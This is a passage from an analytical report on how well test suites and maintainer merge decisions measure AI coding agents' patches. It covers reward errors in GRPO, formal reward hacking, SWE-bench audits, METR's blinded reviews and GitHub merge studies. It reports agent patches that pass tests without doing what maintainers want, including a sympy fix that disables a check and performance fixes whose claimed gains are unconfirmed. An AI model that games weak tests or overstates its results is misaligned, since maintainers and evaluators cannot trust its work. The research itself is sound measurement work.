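An unwanted patch earns a on average and a wanted one earns 1 − b, so wanted patches earn more on average whenever a + b is less than 1. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) study the difference between the two averages, J = 1 − a − b, in *Rate or Fate?* In their simplified model of GRPO, good answers become more common if J is positive and less common if it is negative, and the size of J mainly affects how fast this happens. They then trained a model on Python programming tasks with artificial errors in the reward, and the direction changed at J = 0, as predicted.

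In the invented example, J is 0.55 for the looser tests and 0.40 for the stricter ones. J is the share of pairs of one wanted and one unwanted patch that the tests rank correctly, minus the share they reverse. The looser tests rank 57% of pairs correctly and reverse 2%, while the stricter tests rank 45% correctly and reverse 5%. The remaining pairs are ties. If errors were random and all 1,000 patches were attempts at one task, Rad and colleagues' formula implies that training would start about 15% faster with the looser tests. The tests that are better for training may therefore be worse for deciding which patches to merge unread.

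However, test errors are not random. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that a test suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time. If the tests also always reject a good patch, they rank the wrong program above it in every attempt, however high J is overall. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call such errors systematic in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* and find that the overall error rate does not determine their effect on training.

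A reward that ranks every patch correctly may still not match what maintainers want if some good patches are better than others. Suppose an excellent patch is worth 10 to the maintainers, an acceptable one 8 and a harmful one 0, while the grader gives them 1, 0.3 and 0. One agent always writes acceptable patches, each worth 8 and rewarded with 0.3. Another writes excellent patches half the time and harmful ones the other half, so its patches are worth 5 on average and earn an average reward of 0.5. Training on this reward would favour the second agent, although the maintainers would be better off with the first.

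*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. A substitute reward is "unhackable" if raising its average can never lower the average of the true reward. When an agent can behave in any way, including at random, a substitute is unhackable only if it ranks all possible behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. If the agent is limited to a finite set of behaviours, other unhackable substitutes exist.

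When someone uses the reward to pick the best of several finished patches, it is enough for the reward to rank individual patches correctly. A correct ranking is also enough in training if W and R each have only two values and every wanted patch scores above every unwanted one, but then R equals W. With partial credit, training depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

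*Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers Skalse and colleagues' standard too restrictive. It proposes judging a substitute reward by whether the true reward stays above some threshold during optimisation. By that standard, a coding reward with errors could be good enough if the trained agent still produced patches that maintainers want at an acceptable rate. Researchers would have to check this against maintainers' verdicts on the agent's patches, because the coding reward could keep rising whether or not the rate was acceptable.

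## Tests taken from the contribution

Benchmarks in the SWE-bench format grade a solution with the tests that came with the merged pull request. Their author wrote those tests for one patch, to show reviewers that it worked and to stop later changes from breaking it. A test can serve that purpose even if it calls a new helper function by name or compares a message word for word. The author can also leave a lot out, because other test files cover some of the old behaviour, reviewers read the diff, and some things seem too obvious to test.

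These habits cause errors when researchers use the same tests to grade other people's patches. The tests reject some correct patches because they require incidental details of the author's patch, and they accept some incorrect ones because they don't check what the author took for granted. OpenAI makes the first point in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, explaining that such tests validate a specific change and do not define a standard for every solution.

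Two tasks from sympy illustrate the two errors. In one, a user reported that nthroot_mod, a function that solves equations about remainders, sometimes misses the answer zero. The pull request that fixed this also resolved two other issues with the function. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the task description includes only the first issue while the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the reported problem correctly and still failed. The maintainers would probably have accepted that fix by itself, since the three problems were reported in separate issues.

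In the other task, sympy raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 while automatic evaluation was off. An agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary numbers whenever evaluation was off. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but sympy would now accept a point whose coordinates really were imaginary. The merged patch repaired the check instead. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes this case and counts the agent's patch as incorrect. Neither the issue nor the tests required the check to keep working, presumably because nobody imagined a fix that would disable it.

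### The screening of 2024

OpenAI tried to remove tasks with unfair tests when it created SWE-bench Verified. It recruited 93 Python developers, who first had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that its engineers had labelled. The developers graded the tests of 1,699 tasks from 0 to 3. A 0 meant that every correct solution would pass, a 2 meant that some reasonable solutions might fail, and a 3 meant that the tests were too narrow or too broad, or checked something other than what the issue was about. OpenAI's instructions use the scikit-learn deprecation as their example of a 3.

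OpenAI discarded a task if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 for the tests or the description, or reported another major problem. By this rule, 61.1% of the tasks had unfair tests, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% overall. From the roughly 540 that remained, it chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, including as many of the longer tasks as it could. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the gain did not come only from having more easy tasks.

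At least four in five tasks with an unclear description also had tests that might reject a valid solution. Descriptions were unclear in 38.3% of tasks and tests were unfair in 61.1%, but only 68.3% of tasks were discarded, so at least 31.1% must have had both faults. One likely reason is that the project's developers settled an open question during review and then wrote the answer into the tests. However, a single strict annotator could also have produced both flags.

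The screening covered false acceptances less thoroughly. The instructions include a scale for tests that reject good patches, but annotators could report tests that accept bad ones only in a final question about other problems.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were improving slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests enforced details of one implementation, such as the name of pylint's helper function. In another 26, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't mention, as with nthroot_mod.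 The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500, so the audit implies that at least that share of the benchmark is faulty. The 59.4% cannot apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tests make models fail. o3 regularly passed the tests for the other 362 tasks, which OpenAI did not examine, so those tests are less likely to require details that nobody could guess, but some may be too weak. Even 16.4% is well above the 5% to 10% estimated earlier by Epoch AI, the institute behind Brand and Denain's analysis.

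Aggarwal and Hu had two language models read the description and tests for each of the 500 tasks and judge whether every reasonable fix would pass. They flagged the 117 tasks (23%) for which both models answered no. On a set of tasks with known answers, this method flagged 89% of those that human auditors had found too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It also flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best public submissions solved, but 5% of those that at least 90% of them solved. This supports the view that unfair tests are concentrated among the tasks agents still fail. But the models did not see the repositories, so they may have flagged some tasks over details that an agent could have found in the code.

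A test that requires a detail that can't be guessed can also reward a model for having already seen the change. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, Django's tests required a new parameter, "edit_only", which the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the idea that a parameter of that name might have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, which it had evidently learned from later material in its training data.

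### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Its task descriptions include written requirements and interface details, so an agent should have less to guess. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit and withdrew its recommendation.

An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could read the repository, run the tests and study how models had failed. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision that 200 tasks were broken (27.4%). In the other review, five experienced engineers looked at each task and formed their own view before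 seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

OpenAI sorts most of the faults into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of one implementation that the description does not mention.
- Underspecified descriptions omit something that the tests require and that a reader could not reasonably infer.
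- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass.
- Misleading descriptions point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Low-coverage tests cause false acceptances, and the other faults mainly cause false rejections. The two reviews differed most over low coverage, which was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. In February, OpenAI called tests that check unmentioned behaviour "wide tests", but in July it attributed the same fault to an underspecified description. Either name fits, because changing the tests or the description could fix the mismatch.

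A gap in the description does not by itself make a task broken, since the reviewing agents also checked whether the repository supplied the missing information. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) similarly treats a task as underspecified if a reader could infer necessary information only from the merged patch or its tests.

The engineers began from the description, the tests and the merged patch. If they searched the repository less thoroughly than the agents did, they may have counted as missing some requirements that could be inferred from it, which would help explain their higher total. OpenAI says the difference arose because the agent review was conservative, and both explanations could be true.

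Neither review covered the 445 tasks that had passed the filter, so the real number of broken tasks may be higher. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark. This count includes weak tests and faults in the testing environment, so it is not an estimate of how many tasks reject good patches.

The task with the missing space, mentioned earlier, has a misleading description. The agent must write a method that turns an entry in a table of contents into a line of Markdown, a simple text format. The description specifies the output character by character. In one example, the line starts with a single space, followed by a vertical bar, the title "Chapter 1", another bar and the page number. In a second example, two asterisks come before the space. The hidden tests require two spaces where each example has one, and because they compare the whole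 line, an agent that follows the description exactly will fail.

The test is unfair whatever the maintainers wanted, because it penalises an agent for following an explicit instruction. It is also unfaithful unless the maintainers would have rejected a patch with one space, which seems unlikely for such a small difference.

### Bad patches that pass

Most of these audits looked mainly for tests that are too strict, but Wang and colleagues looked for tests that are too lenient. They examined 877 passing patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all of each project's tests, not only those in files the pull request had edited, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed tests that the merged patch passed.

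The study ignored failures that concerned only coding conventions, such as trailing spaces, which is reasonable when testing whether code works. But a project that tests for trailing spaces presumably wants contributors to remove them, so its maintainers could send back more patches than the study counted as failing.

Next, they built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for differences in behaviour between an agent's patch and the merged patch. It traces how the existing tests reach the changed code and selects up to ten functions on those paths. For each function, a language model receives both patches and the surrounding code, then writes tests that should pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff runs each promising test 20 times with each patch to exclude unstable results. It found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%).

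Such a difference may be harmless, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct. Half of the 22 made the requested change but broke something else, as with sympy's imaginary coordinates. They could not judge the other 51 because the right behaviour was not clear from the issue or the repository.

One undecided patch addressed a crash in Matplotlib, a plotting library, that occurred when a user tried to save a figure for later use. The agent's patch removed the figure's link to its canvas before saving and left the link empty after loading, which is a common way to handle such errors. The merged patch kept the canvas available. A Matplotlib maintainer might have had a firm view about this difference, but the researchers, like the agent, had only the written record. Many of the 51 cases probably depend on tacit intent in the same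 way, although the maintainers may have had no preference in some of them.

From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of the passing patches are wrong, which raises the agents' scores by just over six percentage points. If all the undecided patches were also unwanted, the share would be about 31%. Both figures are shares of the accepted patches, not the false acceptance rate *a*. If the three agents' 623 failed attempts were all bad, the 11.0% estimate implies that *a* is about 13%.

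Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had GPT-4o write extra tests and compared how the merged patch and the agents' patches did on them. When the results differed, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests had been inadequate. They found 26 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Verified. In a similar case from seaborn, another plotting library, a function had to handle missing data in two columns, x and y. The original test removed both values from the same rows. An agent's patch cleaned each column separately and raised an error if the two ended up with different lengths, so it passed that test but failed when only x had a gap.

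On the 26 tasks, the new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed (15.7%). This rate applies only to tasks with tests already known to be weak, so it is not directly comparable with the 11.0%. Yu and colleagues also found errors in the program that reads the test results. For instance, if the report for one test ran over two lines, the program could record a comment as the test's name. Correcting such errors exposed 79 bad patches in SWE-bench Verified that had counted as passes. Across that benchmark and SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 simpler tasks, the new tests and the corrected program together exposed 345 bad patches.

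Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) reported higher rates in an older study, *SWE-Bench+*. They read 251 passing patches from an agent based on GPT-4 and concluded that 31.1% had passed because of weak tests. For SWE-bench Verified, they judged 25 of 112 passing patches (22%) to be incorrect or incomplete. They read each patch alongside the merged one, and the 31.1% includes patches that edited different files or omitted some of the merged patch's logic. Maintainers might have accepted some of these, so the figures probably overstate the share of unwanted patches for that agent. The figures are also weak evidence about current agents.

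### Why maintainers found so few unfair rejections

A finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, seems to contradict OpenAI's first audit. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study of how maintainers judge agents' patches, maintainers reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of the issues.

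The samples are very different. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, where unfair tests are most likely. METR did not select its 31 patches at random; they came from a pilot and a secondary check. The main study covers only three of the benchmark's 12 projects and uses models from 2024 and 2025, some of which failed many tasks because their patches were bad. The sample is also so small that, even if the 27 issues had been chosen at random, one unfair rejection would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 19%.

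Another difference is that OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task was faulty, while the maintainers judged particular patches. Suppose an agent's patch for the pylint task lacks a function with the name that the tests import, and also fails to show the type hints. OpenAI would count the task as faulty because the tests would also reject a good patch without that function name, but a maintainer would agree that this patch should fail. Maintainers can also refuse a working patch because the code is poorly written, whereas OpenAI asked only whether correct solutions would pass.

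Both results can be right. Many of the hardest tasks have tests that could reject a good patch, but most of the failed patches that METR's maintainers saw were bad anyway. METR uses its result to support the assumption that maintainers would refuse every patch that fails the tests. That assumption may be roughly right for weaker agents, but it becomes less reliable as agents improve. Once an agent can solve nearly all the fair tasks, most of its remaining failures will be on tasks with faulty tests.

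### What each repair costs

The most direct fix is to tell the agent what the tests require. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of how researchers judge patches, cites an inspection of SWE-bench Lite in which 10% of the descriptions lacked necessary information, such as a required name or exact string. Adding this information makes the task fairer, but the review points out that it also changes the task, and recommends reporting the source and date of each added requirement. A description based on the merged patch may contain decisions that nobody had made when the issue was opened. If the description states a convention that the agent could have found in the code, the task no longer measures whether the agent would have looked for it.

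Longer descriptions also leave more room for mistakes, as the missing space shows, and they can reveal too much. For *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark covering less common programming languages, an AI auditor masked implementation hints that appeared in the descriptions of 56 of the 202 tasks.

Another option is to loosen the tests. One task in *Longtail-SWE* is to make a project written in Erlang accept a second text format, used by the related language Elixir. Three patches by Claude Opus 5.5 added support for it but converted the text differently from the merged patch, so they failed the tests. *Longtail-SWE* changed the tests to allow either approach, and the same three patches passed.

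Aggarwal and Hu tried this on a larger scale. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for the tasks they had flagged in SWE-bench Verified, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. With the new tests, 61% passed, enough to add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the top 30 submissions. But some of those patches may be bad, since a looser test will let some patches through even if the original was fair. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed too.

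Anyone who loosens a test must decide what it should accept, often with little more than the issue to go on. A requirement missing from the issue may look like an accident of the merged patch even if the maintainers cared about it. For the scikit-learn task, a good revision would accept any clear deprecation warning. A revision based only on the issue might also accept a patch that made the unused argument work, although the project had decided to remove that argument. The looser test would then reduce false rejections but ignore part of the maintainers' tacit intent.

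Adding tests has the opposite effect. The easiest way is to run the project's entire existing test suite, which caught 68 bad patches in the PatchDiff study. This is usually fair to the agent because it has those tests in its copy of the repository and can run them. New tests are riskier. Yu and colleagues spent only $1.60 per task on the model that wrote theirs, but they also had to check the results by hand, and their method works only on tasks that at least one agent has already passed.

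The manual check matters because the merged patch usually supplies the expected answer, so each new test may enforce another incidental choice made in that patch. Adding all of PatchDiff's tests to the benchmark unchecked would fail 260 patches that now pass. The researchers inspected a sample of 77 such patches and could show only 22 to be wrong.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) tries to limit this problem. It adds tests for code the original tests do not reach, without tying them to details specific to the merged patch. It then generates plausible but wrong patches that still pass and writes tests to reject them. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the stronger tests reject about 20% of the previously passing SWE-bench Verified patches from the top 30 submissions. Without maintainers' verdicts on those patches, it is hard to tell how many deserved to fail.

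Researchers can also discard doubtful tasks. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems write tests, used a language model to screen 1,144 existing tasks and exclude those whose tests were weak or tied to one implementation. This avoids the work of repairing each task, but it does not remove tasks at random.

The 2024 screening probably removed tasks that depended on a decision the maintainers had made in the discussion below the issue, if nobody could infer that decision from the issue or the code. The developers would probably have given the description of such a task a 2 or 3. If the tests enforced the decision, the developers would also have had reason to mark down the tests, as in the instructions' scikit-learn example.

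A task with a tacit requirement could therefore pass the filter mainly if a careful reader could infer the requirement, or if the tests ignored it and the gap in the description seemed unimportant. In the second case, an agent receives the same reward whether or not it does what the maintainers want. If developers filter training tasks by the same rules, their agents will rarely need to ask about an unstated requirement that affects the reward.

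To keep such tasks, someone would have to record what the maintainers decided, give the agent a way to ask about it, and write tests that accept any patch consistent with the answer. Correcting the description or the tests would not be enough.

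## The maintainer's decision to merge

A maintainer who reads a patch can notice faults that tests miss, such as a helper function in the wrong module or a fix that will be hard to maintain. It therefore seems natural to set the tests aside and ask whether a maintainer would merge the patch. If the maintainer understands what the patch does, the answer is nearly the same thing as W. But researchers can only observe decisions that people actually make, and these match W only under certain conditions:

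- The maintainer examined the patch and understood it.
- The decision depended on the patch, and not on who sent it or whether someone else had already fixed the problem.
- Another maintainer of the same project would have decided the same way.
- The project merged the agent's own version, without repairs by a reviewer.

A controlled study can make sure that someone examines every patch without being told who wrote it, but on GitHub a patch can be merged without being examined, or by someone who knows who wrote it.

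### METR's blinded reviews

For its March 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed patches for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Agents running five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) wrote 296 of the patches, and 47 were human patches the projects had merged. Of the agents' patches, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 appear to be the failed patches described in the previous section.

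METR loaded each patch into a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue, so that maintainers could review it on GitHub as usual. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. For each patch, they either accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how far it had progressed towards being mergeable. When there were several patches for the same issue, they reviewed them in separate rounds, and METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient over time.

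METR treated every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. On average across the five models, the maintainers' merge rate was 34.9 percentage points lower than the test pass rate. After METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, the gap was 24.2 points (standard error 2.7).

### The 68% baseline

METR bases the adjustment on the human patches. The projects had merged all 47, but METR's maintainers accepted only 68%, or about 32. Since the maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that were once good enough to merge, they probably rejected some of the agents' good patches too. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

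A rough calculation shows the effect. Five models each attempted 95 issues, and 265 of the 475 attempts (56%) passed the tests. Subtracting the 34.9-point gap leaves about 21% that maintainers would merge. Dividing this by 0.68 gives 31%, which reduces the gap to about 25 points. The difference from the published 24.2 may come from rounding and a few corrupted patches that METR excluded.

The baseline is imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't account for this. Given sampling error alone, the true baseline could be from about 54% to 80%. The adjusted gap would then be between roughly 17 and 30 points, which is large even at the low end.

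The adjustment also assumes that maintainers make only one kind of mistake, refusing good patches. Suppose they also accept a share e of the bad ones. If w is the share of test-passing patches that they really want, the share they accept is

0.68w + e(1 − w)

The maintainers accepted about 38% of the agents' test-passing patches (21% divided by 56%). The share good enough to merge was higher, because maintainers also reject some good patches. If they never accept a bad patch, that share is about 56%. If they mistakenly accept one bad patch in ten, it is 48%. Both figures fit METR's summary that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the test-passing patches.

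Some refusals of human patches may have been correct, because the issues are old and a project may have raised its standards since. A maintainer might also have recognised a patch that was already in the project and been more likely to accept it, which would have made the baseline too high.

The progress estimates avoid much of this difficulty. The maintainers rated the human patches as 90% complete on average, and rated 85% of them at least 80% complete, so most of their objections to human work concerned final details. METR repeated its comparison, counting a patch as good if it was more than 80% complete. Without any adjustment, the agents' success rate was 23.8 percentage points lower than under the tests, so objections to small details can't explain the whole gap.

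The adjusted gap also varied by project, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so their gaps may reflect the project's standards or the individual reviewer's. The two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different patches, so the study doesn't show how often maintainers of the same project agree on a patch.

### What the maintainers objected to

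METR sorted the refusals by their main reason. Some patches failed on core functionality, meaning they did not resolve the issue or had bugs. Others resolved the issue but broke other code. A third category, code quality, covers patches that were too verbose or ignored the project's standards. A few refusals had no recorded category.

A core functionality failure involves tacit intent only if the correct behaviour was unstated, as in some of the undecided cases that PatchDiff found. If an issue reports that a function crashes and the patched function still crashes, the agent has failed to fix the stated problem, and the tests were too weak to detect this. The rule against breaking other code usually goes unstated, but any competent contributor knows it. Most project-specific requirements probably fall under the code quality objections, which also cover code that is simply badly written.

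The 24.2-point gap therefore measures how much the tests overstate success by the maintainers' standard, and tacit intent explains an unknown part of it. METR recorded only one main reason for rejecting each patch, so a patch rejected for a bug may also have broken conventions.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing patches. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the merge rate hardly rose, but many attempts went from failing the tests to falling short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models in that area.

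### How far the result carries

Several features of the study affect the size of the gap. Nobody had properly instructed the agents to write tests, so METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing ones, which favoured the agents. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks that normally run on a pull request, although they knew the agents' patches had passed a set of tests.

Each agent had one attempt and received no comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches during review. METR thinks better instructions would probably solve many of the remaining problems, and it doesn't claim that agents can't satisfy maintainers. An agent that could respond to a review would probably close part of the gap.

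The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025. Maintainers' merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence for this trend is weak. When METR kept only the models that led the field when they were released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. These figures are not enough to estimate the gap for current models.

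An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, used harder tasks. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from stdlib-js (a JavaScript library) and hypothesis (a Python testing tool). The issues had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge.

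Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, three had formatting or typing faults, and one had a fault in its core functionality. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one ready to merge.

This result is compatible with the March result, although it looks worse. With only four passing patches, the true merge rate could be as high as 60%. The August reviewers also counted missing tests as a fault, which was enough to rule out all four patches, while the March reviewers ignored missing tests. The human patches in the August study changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in March. METR notes that both projects are large and mature, and that many others have lower standards for documentation and style.

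### Newer models

No one seems to have directly repeated the March study with 2026 models. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest substitute. It presents a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 open-source projects and listed the faults that would stop them from merging a patch. A patch with any of these faults scores zero, and other patches get a quality score.

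Claude Opus 4.8, the best model when the benchmark was released in June 2026, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 34.3% on the hardest 100. In one task it failed, the description asked for a new helper function in a C++ project to handle every warning. Opus 4.8 used the helper to print the first line of a long warning but wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed where the helper prints, the first line would appear separately from the rest. The maintainer had listed this as a reason not to merge, and a careful reader could have inferred the requirement from the description.

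FrontierCode shows that models from 2026 still write working code that a maintainer would send back. It can't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed, because the maintainers wrote their objections into a grader instead of reviewing each patch. The tasks also differ from METR's, and the scores come from a company with a product to sell. Cognition's *GPT-6 Astra is now available in Devin* (2026) places that model within 0.4 points of Claude Fable 5, the leader on a later version of the benchmark, but a ranking doesn't measure how many patches maintainers would accept.

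### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

Merges on GitHub are far more plentiful than blinded reviews. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) took 9,799 closed pull requests from AIDev, a large collection of pull requests by coding agents. All came from projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks). The researchers read a sample of 353 rejected and 364 merged pull requests by hand.

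In 126 of the rejected pull requests (35.7%), the agent had clearly failed, with failing checks or a reviewer who wrote that the change didn't work. Another 110 (31.2%) were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating another pull request, being replaced by a newer change, or being inactive for too long. The remaining 117 (33.1%) had no visible reason for rejection.

Peralta and colleagues conclude that agents' failures were not the main cause of rejection. This conclusion depends on the 117 rejections with no visible reason. If the agent was at fault in all of them, agents' failures account for 68.8% of rejections. Without those 117, the share is 53%. Peralta and colleagues also note that reviewers sometimes close a pull request to enforce a project's conventions without saying so. Some of the unexplained rejections may therefore reflect tacit intent, which a researcher can't recover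 from the record.

In 56 of the 364 merged cases (15.4%), a reviewer either gave feedback that led the agent to revise its work or added corrections directly. These interventions usually concerned missing tests, the setup of automated checks or project conventions, and seldom the core functionality. The merge in these cases is evidence about the corrected patch, so giving the agent's first version the same label would be a mistake.

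The 15.4% is well below the 45% that Watanabe and colleagues found for Claude Code, partly because Watanabe's team counted revisions more broadly. In 288 of Peralta and colleagues' merged cases (79.1%), nobody visibly asked for or made a correction, either because the patch was fine or because nobody looked closely. Amplifying, which tracks agents' pull requests on GitHub, examined a small sample of 268 that were merged in July and August 2026 and found no human reviewer for 54.5% of them.

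### The agent's track record

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) identified 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster or less wasteful. Projects had closed 1,105 of these by October 2025, 57% of them by merging.

Projects accepted a larger share of fixes from agents whose work they had merged before. They accepted 37% of fixes from an agent that was new to them and 31% if they had seen its work but never merged any. The rate was 51% after one to four earlier merges and 70% after 20 or more. Acceptance varied even more with how often the project had merged agents' pull requests in general. Projects that had merged at most 40% of agents' earlier pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Qi and colleagues found no clear link between acceptance and the kind of inefficiency, the presence of tests or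 an attached measurement.

Two pull requests to crewAI, a framework for building AI agents, proposed the same change but had different authors and outcomes. Devin opened the first, which deleted two lines of code that, by Devin's account, duplicated some text. An AI-written review appeared under a maintainer's account, but nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later. W should be the same for both pull requests, but a merge label would mark the first as bad and the second as good.

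A track record can be a sensible reason to trust an agent, since one that has written good patches for a project may well write more. But a track record can also reflect habit, or a person merging their own agent's work. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the person running them. In Qi and colleagues' data, that person also made 81% to 95% of the merges, depending on the agent. Copilot and Devin use separate accounts, so someone else has to merge their work.

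This probably explains much of the difference in merge rates between agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) reports that in 489 Python projects, 90% of Codex's pull requests were merged, compared with 38% of Devin's. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that Codex writes good patches more than twice as often as Devin.

### Merged changes that don't work

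People merged their own agents' performance fixes in 306 cases, 209 of them within an hour. Nearly all the fast merges contain no human comment. The person may have read the code before opening the pull request, but sometimes they clearly missed a fault. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a tool for displaying audio, merged a 19-line Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was supposed to store frequency data so that the program would not recalculate it whenever the user zoomed. But it checks a stored value that it never sets, so the program still recalculates the data each time.

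Qi and colleagues ran the code before and after 30 merged performance fixes, using three sizes of workload. Eighteen fixes delivered the improvement they claimed, and three delivered less. Of the other nine, six brought no significant gain and three made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. One fix replaced a simple search with a faster one that could miss an entry if the user had added entries in descending order, and the project later had to repair it.

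Maintainers merge a speed-up to make the program faster, so most of the nine fixes were probably not what they wanted. A few might still have been welcome because they made the code simpler. Qi and colleagues chose fixes that they could run in isolation. This favours small changes whose gains easily vanish, so the true failure rate may be lower than nine in 30.

They also ran 23 rejected fixes that had claimed a measured improvement, and confirmed only six of the claims. The rejected fixes had simpler trials under different rules, mostly on workloads constructed by an AI agent, so this result doesn't show that maintainers can tell good fixes from bad ones. Only 3% of the rejected pull requests contain a request for a measurement.

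A project may discover only later that a merge was bad, so researchers also check what happens to the code afterwards. Their results so far conflict. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) covers 26,283 merged pull requests over 90 days. Projects reversed Codex's changes about half as often as human changes, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. The rates for the other three agents did not differ clearly from the human rate. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also found that merged agent changes introduced bugs about as often as human changes, or less often. But *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), a study of 182 projects, reports that agents' code needed more corrective work, especially in projects that merged more code without review. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that the conclusions of such studies depend on how researchers measure.

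Codex's low reversal rate is a reason not to assume that quick merges are usually bad. But a useless speed-up can stay in a project for years if nobody measures it, so the lack of a reversal is weak evidence that the maintainers got what they wanted.

### Merge labels as a reward

These studies' findings suggest what an agent would learn if a company trained it with a reward of 1 for each merged pull request and 0 for each rejected one. None of the studies trained an agent this way.

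A reward based on merges would partly reflect which projects the agent sent its patches to. In an invented example, a relaxed project merges 95% of the patches it would want and 75% of those it wouldn't, while a strict project merges 60% and 10%. If 40% of the patches sent to the relaxed project are wanted, and 80% of those sent to the strict one, the relaxed project merges 83% of all the patches it receives and the strict project merges 50%. Training on merge labels pooled from both projects would favour whatever the agent did in the relaxed project, although its patches there were wanted half as often.

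GRPO compares several attempts at the same task in the same project, which would avoid this problem if maintainers judged each attempt on its quality. But a project needs only one fix, so if maintainers merged the first of eight attempts, they would close the other seven as duplicates, however good they were. To score many attempts at one task, the company would have to train a second model on past merges and use its predictions as the reward.

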